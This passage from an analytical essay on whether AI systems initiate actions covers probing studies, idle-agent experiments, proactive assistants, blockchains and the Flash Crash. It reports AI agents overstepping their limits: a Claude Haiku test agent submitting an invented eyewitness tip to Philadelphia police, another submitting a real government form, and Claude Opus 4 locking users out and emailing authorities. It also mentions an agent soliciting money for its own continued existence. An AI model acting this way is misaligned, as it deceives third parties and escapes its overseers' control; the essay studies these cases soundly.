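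This weakens Keshet's point that sampling is not choosing. When a model assigns almost all the probability to one token, the random number has almost no effect on the output. It may still matter at the few tokens where the probability is more evenly spread, and one of those could determine whether the model writes a letter to the engineer or a note to the potter.

When the researchers began the model's reply on a different topic, the model became less certain about what came next. Asvin G. and Lindsey describe this as violating a "cached intention". A topic can thus be settled in advance, although the game of twenty questions suggested that a chatbot may never have settled on the object it claims to have in mind. But greater uncertainty is closer to surprise than to resolve. A committed speaker who is interrupted will try to return to her subject. Testing whether a model does this would require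 examining what it writes after the imposed opening, rather than how certain it is of each word.

Asvin G. and Lindsey do report a causal result, but it concerns confidence. They found an internal measure of how unexpected the latest token was, and changing it changed the model's uncertainty about the next one. This may partly explain another of their findings. They had five assistant models read their own and one another's replies to the same 20 prompts, and every model was less uncertain when reading its own replies than any other model's. The difference was essentially absent in models with about two billion weights and largest in those with about seventy billion.

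They interpret all this as a shift from simulating a character to acting as one, in which the model recognises its outputs as its own. They also consider a more modest explanation, that training on the assistant's replies makes a model confident in that role and each unsurprising token then increases its confidence. The effect appeared after training on example answers, before the model had learned from any rewards for its own. It therefore does not depend on learning from the consequences of outputs, which was the basis of Butlin's case for agency. The models could also report that someone else had started their reply, but this relied on a separate mechanism that ran only when they were asked about it.

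### Choices fixed before the reasoning starts

Many recent models write a passage of reasoning before they answer or call a tool. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, choose what to do before writing the reasoning. Each request described the available tools, if any, and the model's choice was whether to call one.

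They trained a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations at one point into a probability that the model will call a tool. The probability is σ(w·x), where x is the activations, w is a list of weights learned from examples, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They scored the probe by how often it would rank a randomly chosen case with a tool call above one without, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Just before the first word of reasoning, the best probes scored over 90 per cent for both models on two sets of requests, and over 95 per cent in three of the four combinations. The score fell early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. The decision the probe predicted at the start matched the one it predicted at the end more than 80 per cent of the time.

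The requests could explain much of this. If someone asks for a song and the only tool changes the volume, a person who reads the request can also predict that a sensible model will not call the tool. The probe may therefore be detecting how well the request fits the tools rather than a decision. Also, random sampling begins only with the first token, so before then the model's activations are the same each time it receives the same request. If it calls the tool on some runs and not on others, those activations can at most have set the probability of a call.

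Probes can also mislead by detecting an answer the model is about to name rather than one it has decided on. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that just before a model names a possible answer, its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that name. In that study, a probe placed just before a candidate answer in the middle of the reasoning recovered that candidate much better than the model's final answer. This held in two model families, but in another setting, with a different model, task and probe, the final answer was easier to recover. The problem is more serious for Esakkiraja's readings at the end of the reasoning, when a tool call may be about to appear, than for the readings at the start.

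Esakkiraja and colleagues then tested whether changing a model's activations would change its choice of whether to call a tool. They took the average activations before tool calls and subtracted the average before other replies. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, as the model ran. They used 100 new requests for each combination of model, request set and direction (adding or subtracting). The table gives the share of choices that changed at the strongest setting.

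| Model and set of requests | Pushed towards calling a tool | Pushed away from calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

A push of similar size in a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model. The written reasoning usually changed to fit the new choice. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. Under the push, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the changes in reasoning. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases where Qwen switched to calling a tool, and in 53 of those Qwen had invented facts, values or user wishes.

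But the researchers kept applying the push while the model wrote its reasoning, so their results show that activity in this direction can cause a tool call, not that the state before the first word does. When Qwen didn't write out its reasoning, the push towards a tool changed 29 per cent of choices on When2Call, compared with 62 per cent when it did, and the push away changed 18 per cent, compared with 49. The push therefore seems to have worked partly through the reasoning, which should have made little difference if the early state had already fixed the choice. A cleaner test would change only the state before the first word.

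Many choices stayed the same despite the push. In one case the model reasoned for much longer but still called a weather tool, as it had before. This alone doesn't show that the model was committed to its choice, since the push may have been too weak to change it. A change under such a push wouldn't show a lack of commitment either, because the push gave the model no reason to reconsider.

### From cause to commitment

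Suppose researchers found a state in the potter's assistant at 07:02 that predicted the letter to the engineer, and that suppressing this state stopped the letter. This would be relevant evidence because the standard theory requires a cause, but an impulse can be a cause too. The smell of a bakery may draw in a passer-by who had not planned to buy bread and would have walked on if a friend had called. To be an intention in Bratman's sense, the state would also have to persist over time and respond to reasons.

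The researchers could have the assistant read an advertisement for new kilns at 07:03 and see whether it still wrote to the engineer. If any advertisement could displace the state, it would be only a whim. They would also need the earlier test in which the supplier finds the part after all, because a state that no news could change would be a fixation. Finally, they would have to suppress the state and check that the assistant became easier to distract. Otherwise, something else, such as a sentence in its notes, might be keeping it on the plan.

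Notes would matter more for longer plans, because activations last only as long as the computation that uses them. A plan that spans several days has to be kept as text, and each run has to form a new internal state from that text. No result from these experiments could show commitment in the social sense that Fenoglio has in mind.

None of them shows where a goal came from, either. Libet's volunteers flexed their hands because he had asked them to. A user asked for the couplet, and the researchers supplied the word "green". By the time a state appears just before an act, the aim is already in the input or the weights, and the state may look the same whoever put the aim there. Comparing models at different stages of training comes closer, since it shows that assistant training produced the habit of settling on a topic early, but it doesn't explain the aim of any particular reply. To trace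 the aim of the letter, researchers would have to vary its possible sources. If they deleted the potter's standing instruction and the same state still formed when the assistant read the supplier's message, her instruction could not have been the only source. They would then have to examine the manufacturer's default text and the training.

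## Systems given no task and assistants that speak first

Some researchers run language models with no task at all to see what the models do. Unrequested behaviour also occurs in ordinary use. Some assistants now start conversations, and AI agents with a task sometimes do things that weren't in their instructions.

### Ten cycles with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, for ten cycles per run. The model's only tools in each cycle let it save and read notes or send a message to a human operator. The operator gave short answers and did not start conversations. When the model finished a cycle, the software immediately started the next one and supplied the history so far, including the model's closing note to itself.

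Szeider found three patterns in the 18 runs. In one, which he calls systematic production, the model gave itself a project. In one such run, OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, which find good routes by laying scent trails, and proposed a "negative pheromone" to steer simulated ants away from bad routes. It worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. It could not run the program, so it traced the steps in text and found four mistakes.

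The model ran experiments on itself in methodological self-inquiry and built philosophical theories about its own nature in recursive conceptualisation. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 considered the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after all its planks have been replaced, and concluded that its own identity was more like a jazz improvisation.

| Model | Systematic production | Methodological self-inquiry | Recursive conceptualisation |
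|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 runs | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model focused on itself in 11 of the 18 runs, including all nine with Claude and Gemini models and none of the six with OpenAI's. Language models therefore have no general tendency to focus on themselves when given no task. Szeider thinks that training on human text explains the patterns better than self-awareness does. But all six models learned from broadly similar text, so the differences between them probably come more from each company's later training of its assistant.

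Szeider ran each model only three times and set the randomness in picking tokens at or near zero, which makes repeated runs more alike. Even so, Grok 4 showed all three patterns with its randomness at zero. The operator's replies may have contributed to the differences between its runs.

Those replies certainly mattered in other runs. In one Gemini run, the model began by asking what its purpose was. The operator answered that it was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it, and the model then chose emergence as its first topic. In an Opus run, the operator remarked that their exchange could not be an infinite game because he was mortal, and the model made finitude its closing theme.

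The Gemini run also included a small test of self-knowledge. The model predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its own notes instead. It explained that it had felt a pull to consult its core identity before acting. The only evidence of this pull in the record is the model's own report. The o3 run comes closer to Bratman's account of intention, because the model drew up a plan for the program in one cycle and the plan shaped its work in the next.

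Szeider then tested how much a model's report about itself depends on the record it reads. After the tenth cycle he gave each model the others' histories as if they were its own, and asked it to rate its experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). Grok 4 averaged 1.0 when it read its own histories and 9.3 when it read Claude Sonnet 4's. GPT-5's ratings changed less and never averaged above 3.7. This is close to giving the potter's assistant another program's log and asking why it wrote the letter. If a model's account of its experience can depend this much on the transcript it reads, its statement that it chose a topic out of curiosity is weak evidence of curiosity.

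No run produced a request for more capabilities or an attempt to continue after the session ended. The runs don't support the idea that a hidden drive for survival appears once tasks are removed, though a model with a notebook and one correspondent had few ways to show such a drive.

### The instruction to be autonomous

Szeider's prompt told each model, "You have no external task and can do what you want." It also described the model as an autonomous agent designed for continuous exploration, and said that all activity must originate from it and that it must choose what to explore. A person given these instructions at work would take them as an assignment. The model also could not easily do nothing, because the software restarted it whenever it stopped. Each restart was an external trigger, although the prompt said there were none.

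The same difficulty affects a much more public case. Fast Company Middle East's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* reports that in late February 2026 the philosopher Henry Shevlin, then at Cambridge, received an email with the subject line "A note from an unusual reader". The sender claimed to be Claude Sonnet, running as an agent with memory that persisted between sessions. Futurism's *Philosopher Studying AI Consciousness Startled When AI Agent Emails Him* quotes the sender's explanation that Shevlin's work on machine consciousness "addresses questions I actually face".

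Entrepreneur's *Researchers Studying AI Consciousness Are Getting Strange Emails* reported that some agents were contacting researchers without human prompting. In a November post reproduced in NDTV's *Why Google, Other Tech Giants Are Taking AI 'Feelings' Seriously* (2026), Shevlin wrote that agents had begun emailing him "on their own initiative".

The New York Times gave a fuller account in *Study A.I. Consciousness? The Bots Would Like a Word With You*, which Infobae published in Spanish as *¿Estudias la conciencia en la IA?* (2026). The agent belonged to Alexander Yue, a Stanford student of physics and computer science. He had given it internet access, an email service and a credit card, and told it that it was completely autonomous and should decide what it wanted to do. It began to explore its own existence.

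Yue suspects that he pushed the model in that direction. He had addressed it as "you" and called it autonomous, and he thinks this activated what it had learned from people's writing about autonomy and its philosophy. His instruction told the model to find something to do and, if he is right, also suggested a subject. But it did not specify what that something should be, and it did not mention Shevlin, his papers or email.

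Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, explained the email differently when Shevlin made it public. He said that Claude had in effect been told to play an assistant who is humble, curious and unsure of its own consciousness, and that it could just as well play a very different character. The Times account partly supports him. Most chatbots say no when asked whether they are conscious, but Anthropic has trained its model to answer that it doesn't know. Cameron Berg, who studies the possibility of AI consciousness and has received many such emails, acknowledges that they usually come from systems built on Anthropic's models.

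Berg nevertheless thinks that AI systems left to themselves converge on the question of their own consciousness because they have some kind of autonomous interest in it. Szeider's results count against this as a general claim, since OpenAI's models were given the same prompt and designed things instead. The results also show that Yue's explanation is incomplete. If talk of autonomy were enough to bring up the philosophy of autonomy, o3 should have taken up that subject rather than ants. The psychologist Alison Gopnik's remark that it is unsurprising that an AI reflects its training text is similarly incomplete, because it explains why the topic was available but not why one model took it up and another did not.

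Yue's agent later read an article by Anthropic about how these systems work and concluded that it was not conscious. Yue then wondered whether "decided" was the right word for what it had done. A responsive thinker would change its view after reading a relevant article, but so would Birch's character, which he described as disposed to update on the latest papers.

Yue provided the trigger by starting the agent. The model's processing of what it found online determined that it would email Shevlin rather than do any of the countless other things possible with a credit card and an internet connection. Yue supplied the broad aim of finding something to do. The narrower aim of discussing consciousness with a philosopher probably came from both his wording and Anthropic's training, but nobody has tried to measure how much each contributed. The agent guided the writing, while Yue had provided the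 email service and could presumably have withdrawn it.

Jack Parnell's agent ColonistOne, unlike Yue's, had a task. Parnell, a developer in Norfolk, had asked it to market a social network for AI agents. Hindustan Times' *Strange new world* reports that between June and September 2026 the agent sent 2,150 emails to journalists and academics, asking whether it had discovered something new in their fields. About 60 researchers replied, some of them angrily. Parnell called the emails unexpected but did not stop them, because he wanted to give the agent creative freedom. Much like the driver of Frankfurt's coasting car, he could have intervened but chose not to. The case shows that an agent may send strange letters to professors even when it has been given a task.

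A few words in a prompt can also change how boldly a system acts. BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025) quotes Anthropic's finding from test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4's users were doing something seriously wrong. When the model had access to a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative", it frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to the media and the police. The instruction made drastic acts more likely but did not mention the police, and the model's training and the details of the scenario determined which acts it took.

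The emails alone are poor evidence of who started them. Berg could not rule out that a mischievous human had written the one he described to the Times. When an agent asked the philosopher Toby Ord for money to fund its continued existence, he worried that it was a scam. The case of Yue's agent is more informative because its owner came forward and described his instructions.

### Assistants that open the conversation

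An assistant that writes first may look more like an initiator than one that waits, but whether that impression is accurate depends on the mechanism, which the user usually doesn't see. Designers have three main ways to make a system speak unasked, and they often combine them.

| Mechanism | What starts the computation | What settles whether the user hears anything |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | A time that someone has set | Often nothing further, because a message always follows |
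| Event monitor | An event on a list, such as a late delivery | A rule that someone wrote in advance |
| Model that decides when to speak | Each new remark, sound or message | The model's computation on the situation |

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that did research overnight, based on a subscriber's past chats and any calendar she had connected, and showed her the results in the morning. A timer determined when Pulse ran, and the model had some freedom over what to look up. The same year Meta tested chatbots that could send a follow-up message to people who had recently written to them several times, but would not write again if the person ignored it. Meta's rules determined whom the chatbots could message and when, so they could only resume conversations that a person had started.

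The third mechanism, learning from examples when to speak, is the most interesting for the question of initiation. *DiscussLLM* (2025) applies it to group conversations, where an assistant that answered every remark would be annoying. Other researchers have similarly trained models to comment on the important moments of a video and keep quiet through the rest.

It also describes an alternative called Inner Thoughts, in which the system produces a hidden stream of possible contributions while people talk, calculates a score for its "intrinsic motivation", and uses the score to decide whether to join in. A sudden rise in the score can make the system speak at a moment that no human chose, which resembles the threshold crossing in Schurger's model of spontaneous movement. But the score's name doesn't show whether the system is motivated, since the system would speak at the same moments if engineers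 called the score "relevance".

Staying silent at the right times is harder than it sounds. Suppose an assistant listens in the potter's workshop all day and has 200 moments at which it could speak, of which she would welcome 10. It speaks at 9 of these and at 5 per cent of the other 190, or nine or ten unwanted remarks. Slightly more than half of its remarks are therefore unwanted, although it makes the right choice about 95 per cent of the time. An assistant that never spoke would be right about as often. A single accuracy figure is therefore almost useless, and a good test has to count missed opportunities and unwanted interruptions separately.

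*From Reactive to Proactive* (2026) tests voice assistants on four tasks, using 1,182 samples. In one, the assistant has to infer an intention that the speaker has only implied and use a tool to act on it. In another, it has to interrupt when the speaker contradicts her own digital records, for instance by saying that a meeting is on Tuesday when it is on Thursday in her calendar. In the other two, it has to listen for a topic or a sound that the user has named in advance. Several open models fell well short of what the tasks required.

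When the user has named the sound, she has already decided when the assistant should speak, and the assistant resembles a smoke alarm with more capable detection, but when it has to recognise an implied intention, it decides much more for itself. A high score on the first kind of task would show good detection but hardly any initiative, so an average over all four tasks would be hard to interpret.

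Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026), in *ProactBench*, tested 16 models on needs that a user implies without stating. Their 198 dialogues contain 624 points at which a model could act on such a need. In the simplest cases, a single remark implies the need. For example, a potter mentions in passing that she fires her kiln in a wooden shed, and a good assistant brings up the fire risk. In other cases, the model has to combine several remarks. In the third kind, the model has finished the user's request and has to offer something useful about what comes next.

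The models had difficulty offering a useful next step, and their results on six standard benchmarks only weakly predicted how well they did this. General ability is evidently different from the ability to see what to do beyond the request. In all these dialogues, however, the user has already spoken and the model has to reply. The test measures how a model chooses what to say in its reply, and a model could do very well on it without ever starting a conversation.

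A less conspicuous form of initiative is asking a question now because the answer will be useful later. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tests this in agents that work for the same person over a long period. The simulated user normally replies that it has no preference about anything outside the current task, but it answers certain questions with a lasting rule. If an assistant asks the potter once whether it may write to strangers and remembers her answer, it has done something nobody requested and given her more control over the letters it writes later.

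Assistants that share the label "proactive" differ in whose aims they serve. A reminder to end a kiln's heating cycle serves the potter's aim, while a message asking how her week is going may serve a company's aim of getting her to open its app again. In both cases, the model may have chosen the wording and timing. Guidance usually lies with the user once the message arrives, since she can ignore it or switch the feature off, but an assistant that interrupts her aloud has finished its act before she can intervene. How users perceive such a message is a separate question from what produced it.

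### Triggers and what they interrupt

Something outside the system triggered every action described so far. Yue started his agent, software restarted Szeider's models, and a listening assistant needs something to hear. Human acts have triggers too, so triggers alone don't support critics' conclusion that such systems only react. In Szeider's experiment, the trigger explains little of what the model did, because the restart was the same whether the model took up ants or the Ship of Theseus.

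People and language models differ, however, in what they are doing when a trigger arrives. A cook who hears the telephone may let it ring because she is already making a sauce. Between runs, a language model is doing nothing that a new message could interrupt. It can produce an empty reply, but never because it is busy with something else. Critics who say that chatbots merely react may have this difference in mind, and it supports their view better than the mere fact that chatbots have triggers.

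Stored notes narrow the gap. ColonistOne keeps about 460 of them, and a note about unfinished work could give its next run a reason to put off a new request. The hidden stream of thoughts in the Inner Thoughts design narrows the gap further, because a remark then reaches a process that is already under way. But initiation probably does not require continuous activity. A man woken from deep sleep by a fire alarm may run to fetch his neighbour. On the standard theory, he starts that act because his concern for her and his belief about where she sleeps cause it, although both were dormant a minute before. If stored text can play the same role as a dormant belief, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think, then being idle between runs does not prevent a system from starting things.

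### The tip to Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Nobody had asked it to contact the police. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes Haiku, one of the company's small, fast models, as particularly effective at using computers. Unlike Yue's agent, Haiku had a task and a list of prohibitions, so it is possible to compare its actions with its instructions.

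The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's report that the model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", so it had to invent a task to suit each page and then carry it out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

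One of the random pages concerned an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case." It added that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. In an article for PhillyVoice, the law professor Anat Lior points out that the page described no suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

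A spam filter caught the tip, and no detective saw it. According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic found the incident on 28 September, more than ten weeks later. It then shut down the testing process and added another check for future tests.

Anthropic's test process triggered the run and picked the page at random. Anthropic also supplied the general aim of carrying out example tasks. The model selected the act, since it could have invented a harmless task, such as finding the date of the case. It also supplied the particular aim of sending in a tip and invented the sighting. No human was checking the model's actions while it filled in the form, and the spam filter did not guide the act because it worked only after the model had finished.

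The model went beyond the intention behind its instructions, but in one respect it did what it was told. It had to make up a task and perform it, and no rule mentioned forms. A false report to the police is arguably destructive, but someone reading the list quickly might take "destructive" to mean deleting data. The model may even have left the boxes for a name and telephone number empty to obey the prohibition concerning personal data.

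Whether it lied is a further question. Davidson pointed out that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. A man who comes home and flips a switch turns on the light intentionally, but the same act unintentionally warns a burglar he doesn't know about. Submitting the tip could similarly have been intentional as the completion of an example task but not as an attempt to deceive the police.

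Anthropic takes this view. According to Lior, the company said the test records show the model producing sample content for a practice task and not trying to mislead anyone. The text of the tip gives this some support, because it asks the police to make contact but gives them no way to do so. A liar who wanted the police to act would have left a phone number, and one who wanted to stay hidden would have had little reason to ask for a call. The tip reads like an imitation of what people write in such boxes. This makes it less likely that the model intended to deceive, but it does not make the tip an accident in the way a hand spasm is.

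Anthropic attributes this and several similar incidents to persistence, meaning that a model that cannot finish a task as instructed looks for a workaround instead of asking. That fits another case in the same report, in which a model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form and, when the copy would not load, submitted the form on the real government site. It fits the tip less well, since no obstacle had come up. Lior's own explanation seems better. She argues that the model treated anything not on the list of forbidden actions as acceptable, whereas a human worker with the same list would know not to send the police a made-up eyewitness account. But a worker who didn't know that would still be acting when he pressed the button, so her explanation concerns judgement and leaves open whether the model started anything.

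### What a control condition would need

Szeider used one prompt throughout, so his results can show that models differ under that prompt but not what each would do under another. Yue had one agent and one instruction. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the model, an experimenter would have to vary both and test every combination.

Some prompts should leave out words such as "autonomous" and "explore". Others should not address the model as "you", which Yue thought had influenced his agent, or should say only that the system is idle. At least one should allow the model to end the run, because activity it cannot avoid is not evidence that it tends to start things. The models should come from several companies and, where possible, include the same model before and after its training as an assistant, which would test Birch's explanation directly. If Claude kept writing about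 consciousness under every prompt but the version without assistant training never did, that training would be the likely source.

A model that has only a notebook and an operator may write about itself because it has no other subject, so some runs should offer a library of unrelated texts or a half-finished piece of work. The operator should follow a script, or not reply at all, so that the operator's remarks about emergence and mortality don't shape the findings. Each combination should be run many times, at the level of randomness that people use in practice. Whoever sorts the transcripts into patterns should not know which model or prompt produced them.

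For assistants that speak first, the equivalent of an empty prompt is a period of ordinary life when nobody needs help. If an assistant speaks as often during those periods as it does when someone needs help, it is not responding to need, even if some of its remarks are helpful. The experimenter should also compare it with a system that speaks equally often but at random, because even random remarks will sometimes be welcome.

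Such controls could trace a topic or an aim to a prompt, a training process or a chance remark, but they could not establish whether the aim was the system's own.

Experimenters could study the tip in the same way, using copies of real pages that send nothing to anyone. They would give several models the same instructions with different forms, such as a police tip line, a recipe competition and a request for a library card. If a model filled in all of them with equally plausible inventions, it would seem to be completing forms without regard to who reads them. If it entered the recipe competition but left the tip line alone, its choice would depend on the effects of a false entry. A second set of runs could replace the list of prohibitions with Lior's proposal, a list of what the agent may do. If a model kept to that list but still sent false tips under the old one, the result would show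 that the gap in its original instructions led to the false tips.

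## Case studies of blockchains, automated trading and groups of AI agents

The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from one model working alone. In a network, one program's action can trigger another's, so anyone tracing an outcome back to its start has to check whether each program only passed on a signal or determined what happened next.

### A program that cannot start itself

A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, each of which holds a copy and checks every change. Ethereum's ledger also stores programs, called smart contracts, that can hold money and pay it out. Suppose the potter sells her old kiln through such a contract. The buyer pays into it, and the code is written to release the money to the potter on 1 June unless the buyer has objected. When 1 June arrives, the money stays in the contract, because no computer runs the code until a transaction calls it.

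All the computers must reach the same result, so they must run the same programs in the order set by the list of transactions. Somebody also has to pay a fee to run the code. A contract can call another contract only while it is itself running, so a sequence of calls normally starts with a transaction from outside. In Ethereum's original design, that transaction could not come from a contract and had to come from an account with a private key, a secret number that its holder uses to sign transactions. Anyone with a key and enough money for the fee could start one.

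Since later changes, a person who wants something done no longer has to send the transaction from their own account. Under the ERC-4337 standard, in use since 2023, a user can sign a request that another party puts into a transaction. The Pectra upgrade of May 2025 let an ordinary account borrow a contract's code, so one signature can approve several steps. In both cases, someone outside the blockchain still has to submit a transaction.

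A few contracts are a small exception because they run without a user's transaction to trigger them. Since March 2024, Ethereum's rules have required every computer on the network to run one such contract at the start of each block, the batch of transactions added to the ledger about every twelve seconds. The Pectra upgrade added a few more. Ethereum's developers chose these contracts for housekeeping, and the potter can't add hers to the list.

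She can call the contract herself on 1 June, or pay a service such as Chainlink Automation, whose computers check whether the date has arrived and then send the transaction. Lending contracts offer a reward to get someone to trigger them. If the value of a borrower's collateral falls too far, anyone may repay part of the loan and take some of the collateral at a discount, and automated traders race to do so. The winning program triggers the contract, but the contract's rule determines what happens to the loan. Without that program, the outcome would be almost the same, because another would have called the contract a moment later.

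Developers have also given private keys to AI agents. If the potter's assistant had her key, it could read the buyer's complaint about a cracked door, work out a partial refund and sign the payment. The model's computation would have selected the refund, but the ledger would look the same as if she had signed, because a signature shows only that someone or something had the key. Blockchains therefore provide excellent evidence of which program triggered which, but very little about what determined that the first transaction would be sent.

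The network meets one of List's conditions for a group agent better than most committees do, since its shared record is consistent and binds everything added later. It is much harder to find an aim that the network pursues based on that record. In June 2016, someone drained about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, from an investment fund called The DAO by exploiting a flaw in its contract. The computers processed these transactions like any others, but people objected, and about a month later most of those running the network adopted new software that moved the money to where investors could reclaim it. A minority kept the old software, and their ledger survives as Ethereum Classic. The people may not have been a group agent either, because each operator chose which software to run and no common procedure bound those who disagreed.

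### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered most of the loss. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, traced the fall to a large sale on a day when investors were nervous. To protect the shares it held against a fall in the market, a mutual fund company had set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of E-mini contracts, 75,000 in all, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

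Gary Gensler, who then headed the futures regulator, told Congress how such a sale begins (Gensler 2010). An investor picks settings from a menu, such as the period and the order's maximum share of trading, and clicks "OK". The algorithm then starts sending orders. On 6 May, the rule was to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

| New York time | What happened |
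|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, sell contracts they have just bought, and the E-mini falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders exchange over 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | A safeguard at the exchange stops trading for five seconds, after which prices begin to recover |
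| About 2:51 | The program finishes its sale in a rising market |

The program sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, an average of 3,750 a minute. If that was 9 per cent of market volume, the market was trading almost 42,000 contracts a minute. But volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. If two computers pass the same contract back and forth ten times, they add ten trades to the volume, even though neither is programmed to keep it. In the fourteen seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold. Yet their trading added to the volume, and the program sold more as volume rose, as if the market could absorb it.

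The fall in prices spread to individual shares because traders who had bought the falling contracts sold shares to offset their risk. Many automated systems then stopped trading, and some shares briefly traded at one cent. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

On Rammert's scale, the selling program was re-active, since it adjusted its speed in response to the market's volume. A person at the fund started it and set its aim. The rule selected each order, and the people who chose the rule had left price out of it. They could presumably have stopped the program, but the only intervention that clearly changed events was the exchange's safeguard, which also followed a rule written in advance.

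The explanation was disputed before the regulators finished their investigation. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported their early interest in a firm that had sold but not bought between 2:32 and 2:51. NBC5 identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, using an internal document from the exchange's owner. It also reported Gensler's testimony that one sale made up about 9 per cent of E-mini volume during the fall and that nothing suggested the trader had done wrong by only selling. The firm denied that its trades had caused the fall.

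The seller's share of lasting sales was larger than its nine per cent share of volume, because much of the other 91 per cent consisted of contracts passing between traders who did not intend to keep them. This makes it more plausible that its selling moved the market. However, the same firm had made a sale at least as large within the previous twelve months without a crash. That sale took more than five hours, partly because people and several price-sensitive programs had shared the work. The order's size therefore cannot fully explain the crash, though the two days also differed in how nervous the market was.

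Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official account had not convinced everyone in the business. *The Flash Crash*, a study of trading records, found that 15 high-frequency traders had accounted for about a third of E-mini volume over the three days before the crash. It concluded that such traders worsened the crash but did not start it. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with entering large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to charges that included this practice. Regulators said his orders had contributed to the imbalance on the day of the crash, but he had switched off his main program at about 2:40, before the steepest fall. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, said in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

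Nobody seems to have aimed at the crash. Even Sarao, who wanted prices to dip for his own profit, had no evident reason to want such a large fall. But a result can be someone's doing even if they didn't intend it. In Davidson's example, a man who flips a switch alerts a burglar without meaning to, and alerting the burglar is still something he does. In the same sense, if the fund's sale pushed prices down, then pushing prices down was something the fund did, though unintentionally.

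The whole crash is different, because it depended on how hundreds of traders responded to one another. It resembles a path worn across a lawn. Everyone who takes the short cut does so on purpose and helps to wear away the grass, but no one, alone or with the others, sets out to make a path. The path is a result of many actions and need not itself be an action. The crash could be an act of "the market" only if the market had an aim. Its members saw the same prices but wanted opposite things and had no common purpose, so by List's conditions the market was not a group agent.

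It is harder to say which contribution mattered most, because nobody can rerun 6 May without the sale, or with a rule that slowed the selling when prices fell. Even a detailed record of the crash may not show whether a different shock would have started much the same sequence of events an hour later.

### Posts on a schedule

Moltbook, a forum that opened in late January 2026, is officially for AI agents only. Within days, accounts there were discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and announcing the end of humanity. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that the site's database was unprotected, and journalists found that this flaw let people post as any agent on the site. About 17,000 human accounts were running the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed.

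Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate scheduled posts from posts that people had prompted. Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at set intervals, usually of four hours or more, to read the site and perhaps post. Its owner can also tell it to post at any time. Li reasoned that an agent left to its schedule would post at regular intervals, and measured this with the coefficient of variation:

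CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

If an account leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts, the average gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7. The coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation divided by the average, is 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a CoV of 1.3. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

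However, keeping a schedule is different from showing initiative. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours but posts only half the time, depending on what it finds to answer. If the wakings that lead to posts fall at random, its CoV is √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71, and it no longer counts as autonomous. In general, the CoV is √(1 − p), where p is the share of wakings that lead to a post, so an agent that stays silent more than a quarter of the time is not classed as autonomous. The measure is therefore more likely to class an account as autonomous if it posts at regular intervals than if it chooses when to post. At best, it identifies what triggered a post, and it provides little information about what selected the content.

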